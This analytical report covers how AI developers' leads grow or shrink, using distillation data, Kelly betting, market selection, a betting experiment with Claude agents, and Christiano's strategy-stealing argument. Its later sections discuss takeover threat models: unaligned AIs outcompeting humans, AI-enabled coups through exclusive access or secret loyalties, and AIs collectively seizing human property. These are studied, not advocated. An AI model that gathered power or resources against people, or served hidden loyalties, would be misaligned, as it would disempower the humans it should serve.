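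DeepSeek's R1 also shows that distillation preserves some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on the MATH mathematics test and 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 and 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, and they probably still need expensive training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for a good part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but not all of it.

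This unevenness may have affected judgements of how far behind Chinese developers are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But when the British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser, it was far behind the leading American models at turning the flaws into attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The article's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason.

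### Restricted models and concentrated chips

A follower can't train on the answers of a model it isn't allowed to use. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, selected partners in its Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix bugs. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, over 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that early access was very useful, though it doesn't prove that Mythos was responsible for the increase.

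Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models at all. Both practices distort lags measured by release dates. Suppose a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equivalent model four months after that, as soon as it is ready. The measured lag is four months, but the real lag is seven.

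Computing power is distributed even more unequally than access to models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Google controls more AI computing power than any other company, mainly because it designs its own chips. American companies are spending more on data centres than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme cost at their peaks, and individual sites will soon cost tens of billions of dollars. Export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry limit what Chinese developers can buy, although some may smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services.

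Ho guesses, without much confidence, that the gap in ability between American and Chinese developers has stayed fairly steady because the gap in their total computing power has not changed much. If he is right, the steady lag is poor evidence that knowledge would still spread fast enough to keep competitors close if the leaders' advantage in chips grew. He doubted that the gap in ability would narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

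### When AI does the research

A leader can also use its chips to run AI systems that do research. In April 2026, Ho thought AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not yet large enough to change the race. He expected that to change within a few years, and thought AI's help could then widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

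The two findings are compatible. Suppose the tasks that Claude now leads used to take 26 per cent of the total research time, and that Claude finishes them instantly. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole programme runs only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to instantly finish tasks that used to take half the time. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is therefore better evidence of where research is going than of how much Anthropic's research has sped up so far.

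### What a lag in months can hide

A follower's lag in months can shrink even if its gap in capability stays the same. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data indicating that the lag between open and closed models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. But the best models were also improving faster, gaining about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. A constant gap of 8 points would be a lag of twelve months at the earlier rate and just over six at the later one.

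A fixed lag also leaves a wider gap when progress is faster. If progress doubled again to 30 points a year, a follower that stayed four months behind would trail by 10 points instead of 5. Index points can't be converted into the lead ratio $r$, though, because nobody has settled how many points equal a doubling of capability.

Benchmarks may also understate what a rich developer can do with a model that everyone has. According to James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026, early reasoning models stopped improving if they used much more computation on a task than they had in training. For example, a model trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens gained nothing from using a million. Tillman argues that some newer models keep improving well beyond their training limit, at least in some fields, so a developer can benefit from using enormous amounts of computation on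 one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI.

The British institute allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its short tasks. Two developers with the same model would get the same score under that limit, even if one of them could use a thousand times as much computation on an important problem.

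## How better information becomes a larger share of wealth

Better knowledge can make one agent richer than another, which lets it buy more computing power. An agent that is better than its rivals at predicting which drug will work or which company will grow makes better investments, and it can reinvest the profits. Information theory gives the exact rate of this process in the simple case of repeated betting.

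### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them. The teams are equally matched, and a winning bet pays back double the stake. If the wire is always right, he should bet everything on every game, and after $N$ games he has $2^N$ times his original money.

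Now suppose the wire is right only 80 per cent of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest average result, but the average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. After 50 games he has any money left only if all 50 tips were right, and the chance of that is about 1 in 70,000. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the long-run growth rate of his money. He does so by putting 80 per cent of it on the team the wire names and 20 per cent on the other. A correct tip then multiplies his money by 1.6 and a wrong one by 0.4, so its logarithm grows on average by

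$$0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 = 0.193$$

per game. This is also the mutual information between the tip and the result, which measures how much the tip reduces his uncertainty. Before the tip, his uncertainty about an even event is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. After it, 0.500 nats remain, and the difference is 0.193. A wire that is right 70 per cent of the time carries 0.082 nats.

Kelly proved that when the odds are fair, meaning they match the true probabilities, the best growth rate equals the mutual information between the signal and the outcome. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved more generally in 1988 that no signal can raise the growth rate by more than this mutual information.

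A signal can easily add less. Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, show that at fair odds an agent's growth rate is its mutual information minus a penalty for misjudging the signal. Suppose a gambler's wire is right 80 per cent of the time, but he bets as if it were right 95 per cent of the time. His growth rate is only 0.053, lower than that of a gambler who knows his wire is right 70 per cent of the time.

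Reinvestment matters just as much. Kelly mentions a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. After 50 weeks, he would be about $30 ahead with the 80 per cent wire and $20 ahead with the 70 per cent one. If he could reinvest his winnings, the better wire would typically multiply his money by about 15,000 and the worse one by about 61.

### Two bettors in one pool

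Kelly's gambler bets at odds that his own bets don't change, but AI agents that invest in the same markets would affect one another's prices. A simple example is a shared betting pool, like those at many racetracks, with two agents, A and B. In every round, each agent divides all its wealth among the possible outcomes. The agents that bet on the actual outcome then split the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on it.

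Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the agents' shares of total wealth, and let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the fractions of their own wealth that they bet on outcome $x$. The part of the pool that is on $x$ is then $p(x) = w_A\,a(x) + w_B\,b(x)$. If $x$ happens, the new shares are

$$w_A' = \frac{w_A\,a(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad w_B' = \frac{w_B\,b(x)}{p(x)}$$

The odds depend on $p(x)$, which is the same for both agents, so it cancels when we divide one share by the other:

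$$\frac{w_A'}{w_B'} = \frac{w_A}{w_B} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

If each agent bets according to the true probabilities given its signal, the average of $\ln a(x)$ is A's mutual information, $I_A$, minus the event's original uncertainty. B's average is $I_B$ minus the same uncertainty, which also cancels when we subtract B's average from A's. The logarithm of the wealth ratio therefore grows on average by $I_A - I_B$ per round.

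Suppose the event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, A's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and B's 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. The table shows how one round changes A's wealth relative to B's.

| Whose signal is right | Chance (per cent) | Wealth ratio, A to B, is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 1.14 |
| Only A's | 24 | 2.67 |
| Only B's | 14 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 6 | 0.67 |

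The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is $0.193 - 0.082 = 0.110$ (calculated before rounding). After 50 rounds, the ratio has typically grown by a factor of $e^{5.5}$, or about 250. If the agents started with equal wealth, A then holds 99.6 per cent of the total. But B is ahead after 50 rounds about one time in eight, because luck can outweigh better information.

The ratio would be the same if both agents bet against a bookmaker at fair odds, but B would typically become 61 times richer. In the pool, B can win only from an agent that knows more, so its share falls from 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

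### Leaking or selling the signal

If B obtains A's signal after 50 rounds and uses it instead of its own, both agents place the same bets from then on, so the ratio of A's wealth to B's stays at 250. A follower can catch up in capability by copying a leader's methods, but copying A's forecast does not recover the money B lost before it had the forecast.

B can do better by combining A's signal with its own. If their errors are independent, the two signals together carry 0.246 nats, compared with 0.193 for A's alone. B then gains on A by 0.053 nats per round, and typically catches up after another 104 rounds and then takes the lead. If A also obtains B's signal, they have the same information again and the ratio of their wealth stops changing, so whichever agent is ahead stays ahead.

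A could also sell the signal. Arrow's disclosure problem is less serious here than for a single invention, because A can publish old forecasts to show how good they were. In Moffett and Eckford (2021), *To Code, or Not to Code, at the Racetrack*, the seller charges a fixed amount plus a commission proportional to the information it supplies.

Suppose A and B are equally rich and B pays A 5 per cent of its wealth for the next signal. Since both then have the signal, their bets don't change the ratio of A's wealth to B's, but the fee raises it by a factor of $1.05/0.95$, or 0.100 nats. That is nearly as much as A would gain by keeping the signal secret. At a price of about 5.5 per cent, A's lead would grow as fast as it would with no sale, and at any higher price B would lose ground faster. Here too, two agents that care only about their shares can't both gain from a sale.

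Suppose a third bettor, C, has no signal and always splits its money evenly. A's wealth relative to C's depends only on what A and C bet, so selling the signal to B doesn't slow A's gains on C, and the fee adds to them. But the signal also lets B take more of C's money, so when C has almost nothing left, A shares the pool with a richer B than if it hadn't sold.

### Market selection and Bayes' law

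Economists call this process market selection. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that competition drives out people who behave irrationally. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992) and Alvaro Sandroni (2000) later examined when markets favour traders who predict accurately. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, count a trader as surviving if its share of wealth stays above a fixed positive level in the long run. If each trader always divides its wealth in the same proportions, and one trader's proportions match the true probabilities, that trader ends up with all the wealth.

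The market also learns as money changes hands. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that when all traders bet as Kelly recommends, the market's probability for an event is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If trader $i$ gives the event probability $p_i$ and the market gives it $p_m$, the trader's wealth after the event happens is

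$$w_i' = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{p_m}$$

Bayes' law has the same form. It updates the probability that a hypothesis is true by multiplying it by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then dividing by the overall probability of what happened. Here, a trader's share of wealth takes the place of the probability that the trader is right. Suppose two traders with equal wealth give an event probabilities of 80 and 30 per cent, so the market probability is 55 per cent. If the event happens, the first trader's share rises from 50 per cent to $0.8 \times 0.5 / 0.55$, or 73 per cent.

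Beygelzimer and her colleagues simulated 100 traders with equal wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about how often an event would occur. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, traders whose beliefs were near two-thirds held most of the wealth, which was distributed as Bayes' law would distribute probability. The market's forecasts are never much worse than the best trader's. If each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the market's total score falls short of the best trader's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader that starts with 1 per cent, the limit is 4.6 nats, however many rounds there are.

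*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) shows that if some agents use strategies that let them survive against any opponents, the market's forecasts converge to the best predictions possible from the available information.

Agents that learn as they bet can end up with unequal wealth even if they all learn the truth. Easley and colleagues measure each agent's regret, which is how much less its log wealth has grown than it would have under the best fixed bets in hindsight. The ratio of two agents' wealth changes only with the difference between their regrets. If one agent's regret after $T$ rounds is $\ln T$ and the other's is $2\ln T$, the faster learner's wealth relative to the other's has grown by a factor of $T$. After 1,000 rounds, that is a factor of 1,000, even though both agents now forecast almost equally well.

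Learning quickly is risky if the speed comes from strong assumptions. Suppose an event happens 80 per cent of the time, but an agent considers only two possibilities, 75 and 50 per cent. It quickly settles on 75, and its wealth then falls behind that of a rival that knows the true probability by 0.007 nats per round, or a factor of about 1,100 after 1,000 rounds. An agent that starts by considering every probability equally likely learns more slowly but typically falls behind by a factor of only about 20 over the same period. Easley and colleagues prove that even tiny random errors in how an agent updates its beliefs can eventually ruin the agent. So an AI with more data than its rivals could still lose to them if its model of the world is slightly wrong and it can't correct the error.

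### When better information is not enough

Market selection favours accurate agents only under certain conditions. One is that all agents reinvest the same fraction of their wealth. If A's owners withdraw 11 per cent of its wealth each round while B reinvests everything, the withdrawals slightly exceed what A gains from its better signal, and B's share of the wealth gradually grows.

Another condition is a complete market, which means that agents can bet on every outcome that matters. An agent may know that a new method will succeed but have no way to invest in it, perhaps because the developer is private and doesn't want outside money. The operator's charges also stop agents from profiting from weak but informative signals. If a winning bet on an event with a 50 per cent chance pays back 1.8 times the stake instead of double, betting is worthwhile only with a signal that is right more than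 55.6 per cent of the time.

In *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), the agent with the most accurate forecast dominates if the agents disagree only about the average growth rate. The outcome is less simple when overconfident and underconfident agents compete.

New agents can prevent any one agent from taking permanent control. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market where this happens because newcomers with random beliefs occasionally replace existing agents. The agents bet on an event whose true probability is their average opinion, such as whether an influential journalist will write an optimistic article. The market price weights opinions by wealth, so it differs from the true probability, and some agents profit from the difference by accident. The market doesn't favour accurate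 agents, and the agents never come to agree. They all receive the same income, but lucky bold bets make some of them far richer than the rest.

Prices can also reveal the leader's information. In the pool above, B did not see A's bets before placing its own. If B could watch the odds change, it might work out A's signal without paying for it. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that among fully rational traders the price is at least as informative as anyone's own belief, so each trader should accept the price. Traders would then have no reason to bet.

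Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices revealed everything, nobody could recover the cost of gathering information, so nobody would gather it. Suppose it costs A 5 per cent of its wealth each round to produce the signal, and B can read the signal from the odds for free. They then place the same bets, but only A pays for the signal, so its wealth relative to B's halves about every 14 rounds. A would keep producing the signal only if the odds hid enough of it for A to earn back the cost.

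Less informed agents can protect themselves by giving some weight to the market price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction of the Kelly bet is equivalent to averaging one's own belief with the market price. An agent that relies entirely on the market price neither gains nor loses. B could therefore keep its share of the wealth this way if enough other traders were setting the price, but it would give up any profit from what it knows.

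### When bets change the outcome

A rich investor can help a company succeed just by backing it. Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd (2009) studied this feedback in *The Reality Game*, using a coin whose chance of landing heads can depend on how much money is bet on heads. Their simulations of the coin's behaviour had 29 players with equal wealth. Each player bet a fixed fraction on heads, and the fraction differed from player to player.

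If the coin is fair however people bet, the player who splits their money evenly between heads and tails eventually gets nearly all the money. At the other extreme, the chance of heads equals the share of money bet on heads, so no belief about the coin is objectively correct. One player still ends up with nearly everything, but each of the 29 players is equally likely to be the one. The first few tosses make some players richer, and their larger bets move the chance of heads closer to the share they bet on heads. After 1,000 tosses another player can still overtake the leader, but after 100,000 that is extremely unlikely.

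Cherkashin and colleagues also added a player who knows everyone's strategy and wealth. In one strongly self-reinforcing version, this player's opponent always splits its money evenly. The informed player can only break even with less than a third of the wealth, but with more than a third it can push the coin towards one side and profit from the resulting bias. In this case, a rich agent earns higher returns than a poor one with the same knowledge because its wealth lets it influence the outcome.

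One player ended up with nearly all the wealth in every version of the paper's betting game, including one where betting on heads made heads less likely. The paper suggests this might not happen if money could enter from outside.

### A market of Claude agents

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested whether AI agents follow these rules. Qian, an independent researcher, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and published the predictions and allowed margins of error before running the tests they applied to. The July 2026 preprint also covers a separate experiment on how populations of agents respond to incentives.

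In the main betting test, three coin flips determined which of eight equally likely outcomes occurred. Each agent received a signal, such as the result of one flip or a reading that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and gave a probability for every outcome. From these probabilities, Qian calculated how much information each agent claimed to have and how fast its wealth would grow if it bet accordingly against the others. The difference in growth should equal the difference in information. Across four arrangements of signals, the largest error was 46 millinats (thousandths of a nat), just within the permitted 50.

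The result shows that Claude can give accurate probabilities in simple problems and is not badly overconfident, but it adds little evidence about how markets work. If the agents' probabilities are exactly right, the two differences are equal by algebra, because the odds cancel. Qian also calculated the growth rates from the stated probabilities rather than observing them in actual betting.

Qian also measured what agents could gain by pooling their signals. A signal normally adds less when an agent already has others. In the earlier example, signals worth 0.193 and 0.082 nats separately were worth 0.246 together, less than their sum of 0.275. As a control, Qian designed a case of synergy, in which two signals are worth more together than separately. One signal is a random coin flip, and the other shows whether that flip matches the event. Neither is useful alone, but together they reveal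 the event completely. An agent that received both got 0.621 of the possible 0.693 nats, so two agents with nothing worth selling separately could profit by exchanging what they know.

More information did not always help, however. In one arrangement, two signals were enough to identify the outcome. An agent with both identified it perfectly and earned 2.08 nats, but an agent that also received a third, redundant signal earned only 1.77. With three unreliable readings, an agent earned 0.64 of a possible 1.10 nats. Exchanging information may therefore spread less usable knowledge than is mathematically possible.

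Qian last ran a live market of 40 rounds five times. Three agents observed the same coin flip through sensors that were right 100, 90 and 75 per cent of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor finished with at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth in all five runs. In four runs, the full ranking by wealth matched the ranking by information. In the fifth, the other two agents tied at zero.

This was an easy test of market selection. A perfect sensor provides 0.325 nats more information per round than one that is right 90 per cent of the time, so the theory predicts a wealth ratio of more than 400,000 to one after 40 rounds. If two agents had sensors that were right 80 and 70 per cent of the time, the less informed agent would be ahead after 40 rounds about one time in seven. That closer contest would better test how reliably markets pick out the best-informed agent.

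Agents with equal information did not always end up equally wealthy. In a second live market, two agents received identical signals and should have finished with the same wealth. They did in two runs, but in two others they split the wealth 75 to 25 per cent and 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. According to Qian, the agents bet everything on the outcomes they thought possible, so a single round in which they happened to bet differently left a lasting gap. The remaining run failed because nobody had bet on the actual outcome.

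All the agents used the same model, and no one has repeated the experiment with models from another company. The agents saw only the previous round's odds, so a less informed agent couldn't infer the current signal from them. Nobody could sell a signal, join the market or leave it. The pool was closed, so an agent could gain only what the others lost. In a growing economy, a less informed agent can become much richer even while its share shrinks, as B does when it bets against a bookmaker.

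## When equal access to technology keeps shares of power constant

When the less informed bettor in the pool got its rival's signal, the ratio of their wealth stopped changing, but the bettor did not win back what it had already lost. Shared technology can likewise stop a lead from growing without closing it. Whether it does depends on what "equal access" means and who has it.

### Knowing a method, running it and being allowed to use it

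"Access to technology" can mean knowing how a method works, owning the machines to run it, or having permission to use it, and an agent can have one of these without the others. A patent discloses how an invention works but forbids others to use it. Anyone can download a large open-weight model, but serving it to millions of customers takes more chips than most people could buy. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws without knowing how Anthropic had built it, while a rival developer with plenty of chips could not use it.

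The assumption of equal access to technology covers knowledge and permission, but not machines.

### Why shares stay the same

Suppose every agent turns capital (chips, power stations and so on) into output with the same efficiency $a$, saves the same fraction $s$ of its output, and loses a fraction $\delta$ of its capital to wear each year. Agent $i$'s capital $K_i$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dK_i}{dt} = (sa - \delta)\,K_i$$

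Nothing in the bracket depends on which agent it is. All the agents therefore grow at one rate, and each one's share stays where it began:

$$\frac{K_i(t)}{\sum_j K_j(t)} = \frac{K_i(0)}{\sum_j K_j(0)}$$

With $a = 0.5$, $s = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the growth rate is 0.10 a year. Three agents that start with 50, 30 and 20 units have 369, 222 and 148 after twenty years. The gap between the richest and the poorest has grown from 30 units to 222, but the three shares are still 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If an invention then doubles $a$ for everyone on the same day, the growth rate rises to 0.25 and the shares stay the same, so even very fast growth doesn't concentrate wealth by itself.

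Learning from the leader can't narrow the gap here, because the agents already use the same methods and differ only in capital. Hanson listed differences in resources first among the factors in his book with Yudkowsky.

The shares also depend on when access becomes equal. Suppose A and B start with equal capital, but B works at half of A's efficiency for ten years before it gets A's methods. During those years B's capital grows at 0.025 a year and A's at 0.10, so B's share falls from 50 to 32 per cent. Once access is equal, B's share stays at 32 per cent.

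So equal access preserves the existing distribution. An agent that holds 80 per cent of the world's capital and could use it to overpower the others will still be able to do so in a century. Three agents with a third each will remain equal. This holds only while returns, saving rates and property rights stay as assumed, because even small departures compound.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) extends the idea behind the calculation above from capital to influence of any kind. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve) could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy. That strategy would give the humans a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is influence they can decide how to use later.

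The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, pretend it hadn't happened, and follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Christiano needed the assumption for an argument by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AIs control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, each of which acquires influence as effectively as the AIs do, then by symmetry each group ends up with as much influence as the AIs, and humans keep 99 per cent. If large groups acquire influence more effectively than small ones, the humans can combine and do better still.

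The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that because humanity now has all the power, it can lose power against its will only by making a mistake. But humans could make several kinds of mistake, and some of the problems don't come from mistakes at all. The argument requires that people can understand and copy what the AIs are doing, that they want what the strategy would bring them, and that the total at stake doesn't shrink when the two sides fight.

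In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote that humans may be unable to understand an AI's strategy if it is complex or subtle, in which case they couldn't steal it. Christiano expected people to have their own AIs do this for them. When such an AI decides which resources are worth having, he wrote, it would draw on everything the unaligned AIs know about the question. The person wouldn't need to understand the strategy.

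That answer assumes people can build AIs that are as capable as the unaligned ones and also work for them. Wei Dai thought these requirements conflict, because an AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes, which a less deferential rival can exploit. Christiano had earlier described AIs with very modest aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and an AI like that seems unlikely to win a contest for the future. Christiano replied that he had in mind a user who wants the AI to gather influence and keep the user in control of it. He also meant what the user would want after reflection, which may differ from what the user says now. When another commenter listed six ways in which such preferences could be "short-term", Christiano said he meant only two of them. The exchange clarified what kind of AI he hoped for, but nobody showed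 how to build one.

Wei Dai suggested that strategy-stealing is better described as a goal than an assumption. He thought that if it proved too hard to achieve, people should work on something else, such as getting far enough ahead to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or having the world's governments coordinate to prevent them. Either approach could end in a singleton.

#### Strategies that suit only some goals

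Even a strategy that people can copy may not get them what they want. An AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything it has, while people also want to enjoy some of their wealth now. Christiano approximates this by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. If humans hold 99 of every 100 units of resources and devote 40 per cent of them to the long term, they have 39.6 units invested there against the AIs' one. The AIs' share of long-term influence is then about 2.5 per cent instead of 1. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, because afterwards both sides can invest in the same way.

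Wei Dai thought this conclusion was premature. If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term, even a one-time loss could deprive them of a large part of the future's potential value. The size of the loss depends heavily on the 40 per cent figure. At 2 per cent, the AIs would have about a third of long-term influence.

Christiano added that the argument can also fail if some people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. They could copy the winning strategy but choose not to, so anyone who shares their original values loses influence.

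#### Conflict that destroys value

Taylor treats influence as a fixed total that the players divide. But war can shrink the total, and one side may lose much more than the other. Suppose people and AIs hold 50 units each. In a war, people would lose 30 units, because they need cities, farmland and breathable air, but the AIs would lose only 5. People would be left with 20 and the AIs with 45, so peace preserves 35 units. If they bargain and split those 35 units equally, people end up with 37.5 and the AIs with 62.5, even without a war.

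People can copy the threat, but it leads to the same war, which still hurts them more. The two sides have equal resources and equal knowledge of strategy, but the outcome is unequal because their goals depend on different things. This objection would still apply even if people had AIs that served them perfectly.

People may also rule out some strategies that they could carry out. An AI that ignores the law can steal money or break into computers, while people's own AIs may refuse to do either. Christiano's argument therefore depends on equal access in all three senses: people have to know the strategy (or have an AI that does), have the means to pursue it, and be free to use it.

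### What openness changes

Openness is the policy closest to equal access. Bostrom uses the word to mean releasing source code into the public domain as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. This gives everyone the knowledge and permission to use a new technology, but its developer can still profit from knowing before anyone else that it works, for example by trading shares.

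Bostrom expected openness to favour people who were already rich and powerful, because computing power is easy to buy and governments can partly control it. If everybody has the same algorithms, influence after the arrival of advanced AI should roughly follow wealth and power before it, as the constant-shares result predicts. A secret algorithmic breakthrough depends more on luck. Bostrom thought a single company or small group was more likely to make one than to acquire most of the world's computing power, which he considered fairly widely distributed in 2017. Acquiring most of it looks less remote now that a few American companies own so much.

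But openness could also help a small group. In a completely closed world, each group must make every discovery itself, which favours large groups more than in proportion to their size. In an open world, groups share discoveries, and the winner may be whoever adds the last one. Suppose one laboratory has ten researchers and ten other people work alone. If the odds of winning are proportional to the square of a group's size, the laboratory wins about 91 per cent of the time. If they are proportional to size, it wins half the time. So openness makes it more likely that a very small group comes to dominate if chips are plentiful and the last obstacle is an idea, but less likely if chips are the bottleneck.

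#### Tighter races

Bostrom worried mainly about how a small lead affects safety. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can wait and stay ahead, but one that is seven weeks ahead, about as long as the typical frontier model has lately stayed on top, will lose its lead if it waits. More competitors make the problem worse. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to wait, the chance that all will wait is 73 per cent with three developers and 12 per cent with twenty.

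Some safety measures also make an AI less effective for as long as it uses them. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If everybody has the same algorithms, a leader with half the world's chips that accepts this handicap is only as capable as a rival that skips the safety measures and has 0.5 per cent of the chips. A leader with better algorithms that it keeps secret might be far enough ahead to accept the handicap for a while and use the time to arrange a worldwide agreement.

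Openness spreads the benefits of AI more widely, which was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible" with AI, so that no small group would have a monopoly on its power. Bostrom agreed that openness makes such a monopoly less likely. He also thought that competitors who believe they will share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to rush, which improves safety.

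But they have to believe it. A developer could share its work while the stakes are low and stop sharing when advanced AI is near. That would avoid much of the danger of a tight race, but a policy the developer can reverse doesn't guarantee that it will share anything when sharing matters most.

Bostrom also did not think that a balance between many AIs would necessarily protect people. AIs built from the same public code may share the same flaw. Even if they hold one another in check, they may do so for their own ends. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species. In the hopeful version of this future, AIs compete for human customers as companies do, under a state strong enough to enforce the law. In a less attractive version, the AIs are like the stronger powers of seventeenth-century Europe, and human populations are like small principalities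 looking for a protector.

### Exclusive access

A developer decides who may use its best model, which can give it an advantage that no amount of published research removes. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe exclusive access to powerful capabilities as one of three main ways AI could help a small group seize power, along with AIs made loyal to a particular leader and AIs with secret loyalties. Coup plotters have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. A group with sole use of AIs that can plan, persuade and break into computers would need fewer people, and its opponents would have no comparable AIs to defend themselves with.

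The argument is about who has permission to use such AIs. Opponents may understand in principle how the AIs work, and may even have chips, but still be helpless for the months it takes to build their own. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share strong capabilities with several independent bodies.

Project Glasswing did something like this with Mythos, but Anthropic chose the partners, and everyone else had to rely on its judgement. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the EA Forum, calls the project a useful precedent because it strengthened the defences of important organisations before the general release of a model with much better hacking skills. The post also warns that the project let a few private actors decide who could use a strategically important technology and who could prepare for it.

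Letting everyone use the model instead would also spread whatever is dangerous about it. Bostrom imagines a future in which it is cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism and very expensive to defend against one. The more independent actors have the technology, the more likely it is that one of them releases the organism by accident, as blackmail or in a war. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the risk that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five actors and over 99 per cent with 500.

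A few holders could therefore be safer than either one or thousands. Two or three independent organisations with the same capabilities might be enough to expose or resist a coup, and adding hundreds more would mainly increase the risk of misuse. The case for wider access is stronger when a capability mostly helps defenders, such as finding bugs in one's own software. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case, with tiers of openness that depend on a risk assessment and on how safe the model has proved to be. No common standard for this exists yet, and the paper finds large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions.

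### Equal among whom?

So far, "everyone" has mostly meant developers or AIs. But Yudkowsky pointed out that humans can't install an AI's improvements in their brains. AIs could therefore have perfectly equal access among themselves while humans have hardly any.

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a later post about his debate with Hanson, gives Hanson's reply that people could still thrive if they owned a lot of resources and property rights kept AIs from taking those resources by force. Hanson argued that AIs would respect those rights because breaking them could lead, step by step, to AIs fighting each other for resources.

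The constant-shares result supports the idea that people can profit from an improvement without installing it in themselves. If they own the chips that improved AIs run on, and save the same fraction of their income as the AIs do, their share of the world's capital stays the same.

The rising-tide post disputes the second half. It assumes for the sake of argument that Hanson is right about AI progress, in which case many organisations share ideas and the world economy grows peacefully. But it argues that keeping biological humans alive becomes a less profitable use of resources as AIs improve, and that property rights have given way in the past when the gains in efficiency were large enough. For example, farmers took nomads' land by force instead of buying it, and English landowners used force to enclose land that villagers had shared.

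People can lose everything in this way without any AI becoming dominant. Suppose people own 40 per cent of all resources and three AIs own 30, 18 and 12 per cent. If the AIs seize everything people have and divide it in proportion to what they already own, they end up with 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the same ratio as before.

According to the post, the AIs probably wouldn't turn on one another after robbing humans. If a piece of land produces 1 unit when humans use it, 7 when an ordinary AI does and 10 with the best methods, then using those methods on human land adds 9 units, but using them on an ordinary AI's land adds only 3. The AIs can also get those 3 units without a fight if one teaches the other its methods, which it can't do with humans. On this view, the exchange of information that keeps peace among the AIs also makes it safer for them to rob people, since they have less reason to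 fear that they will be robbed next.

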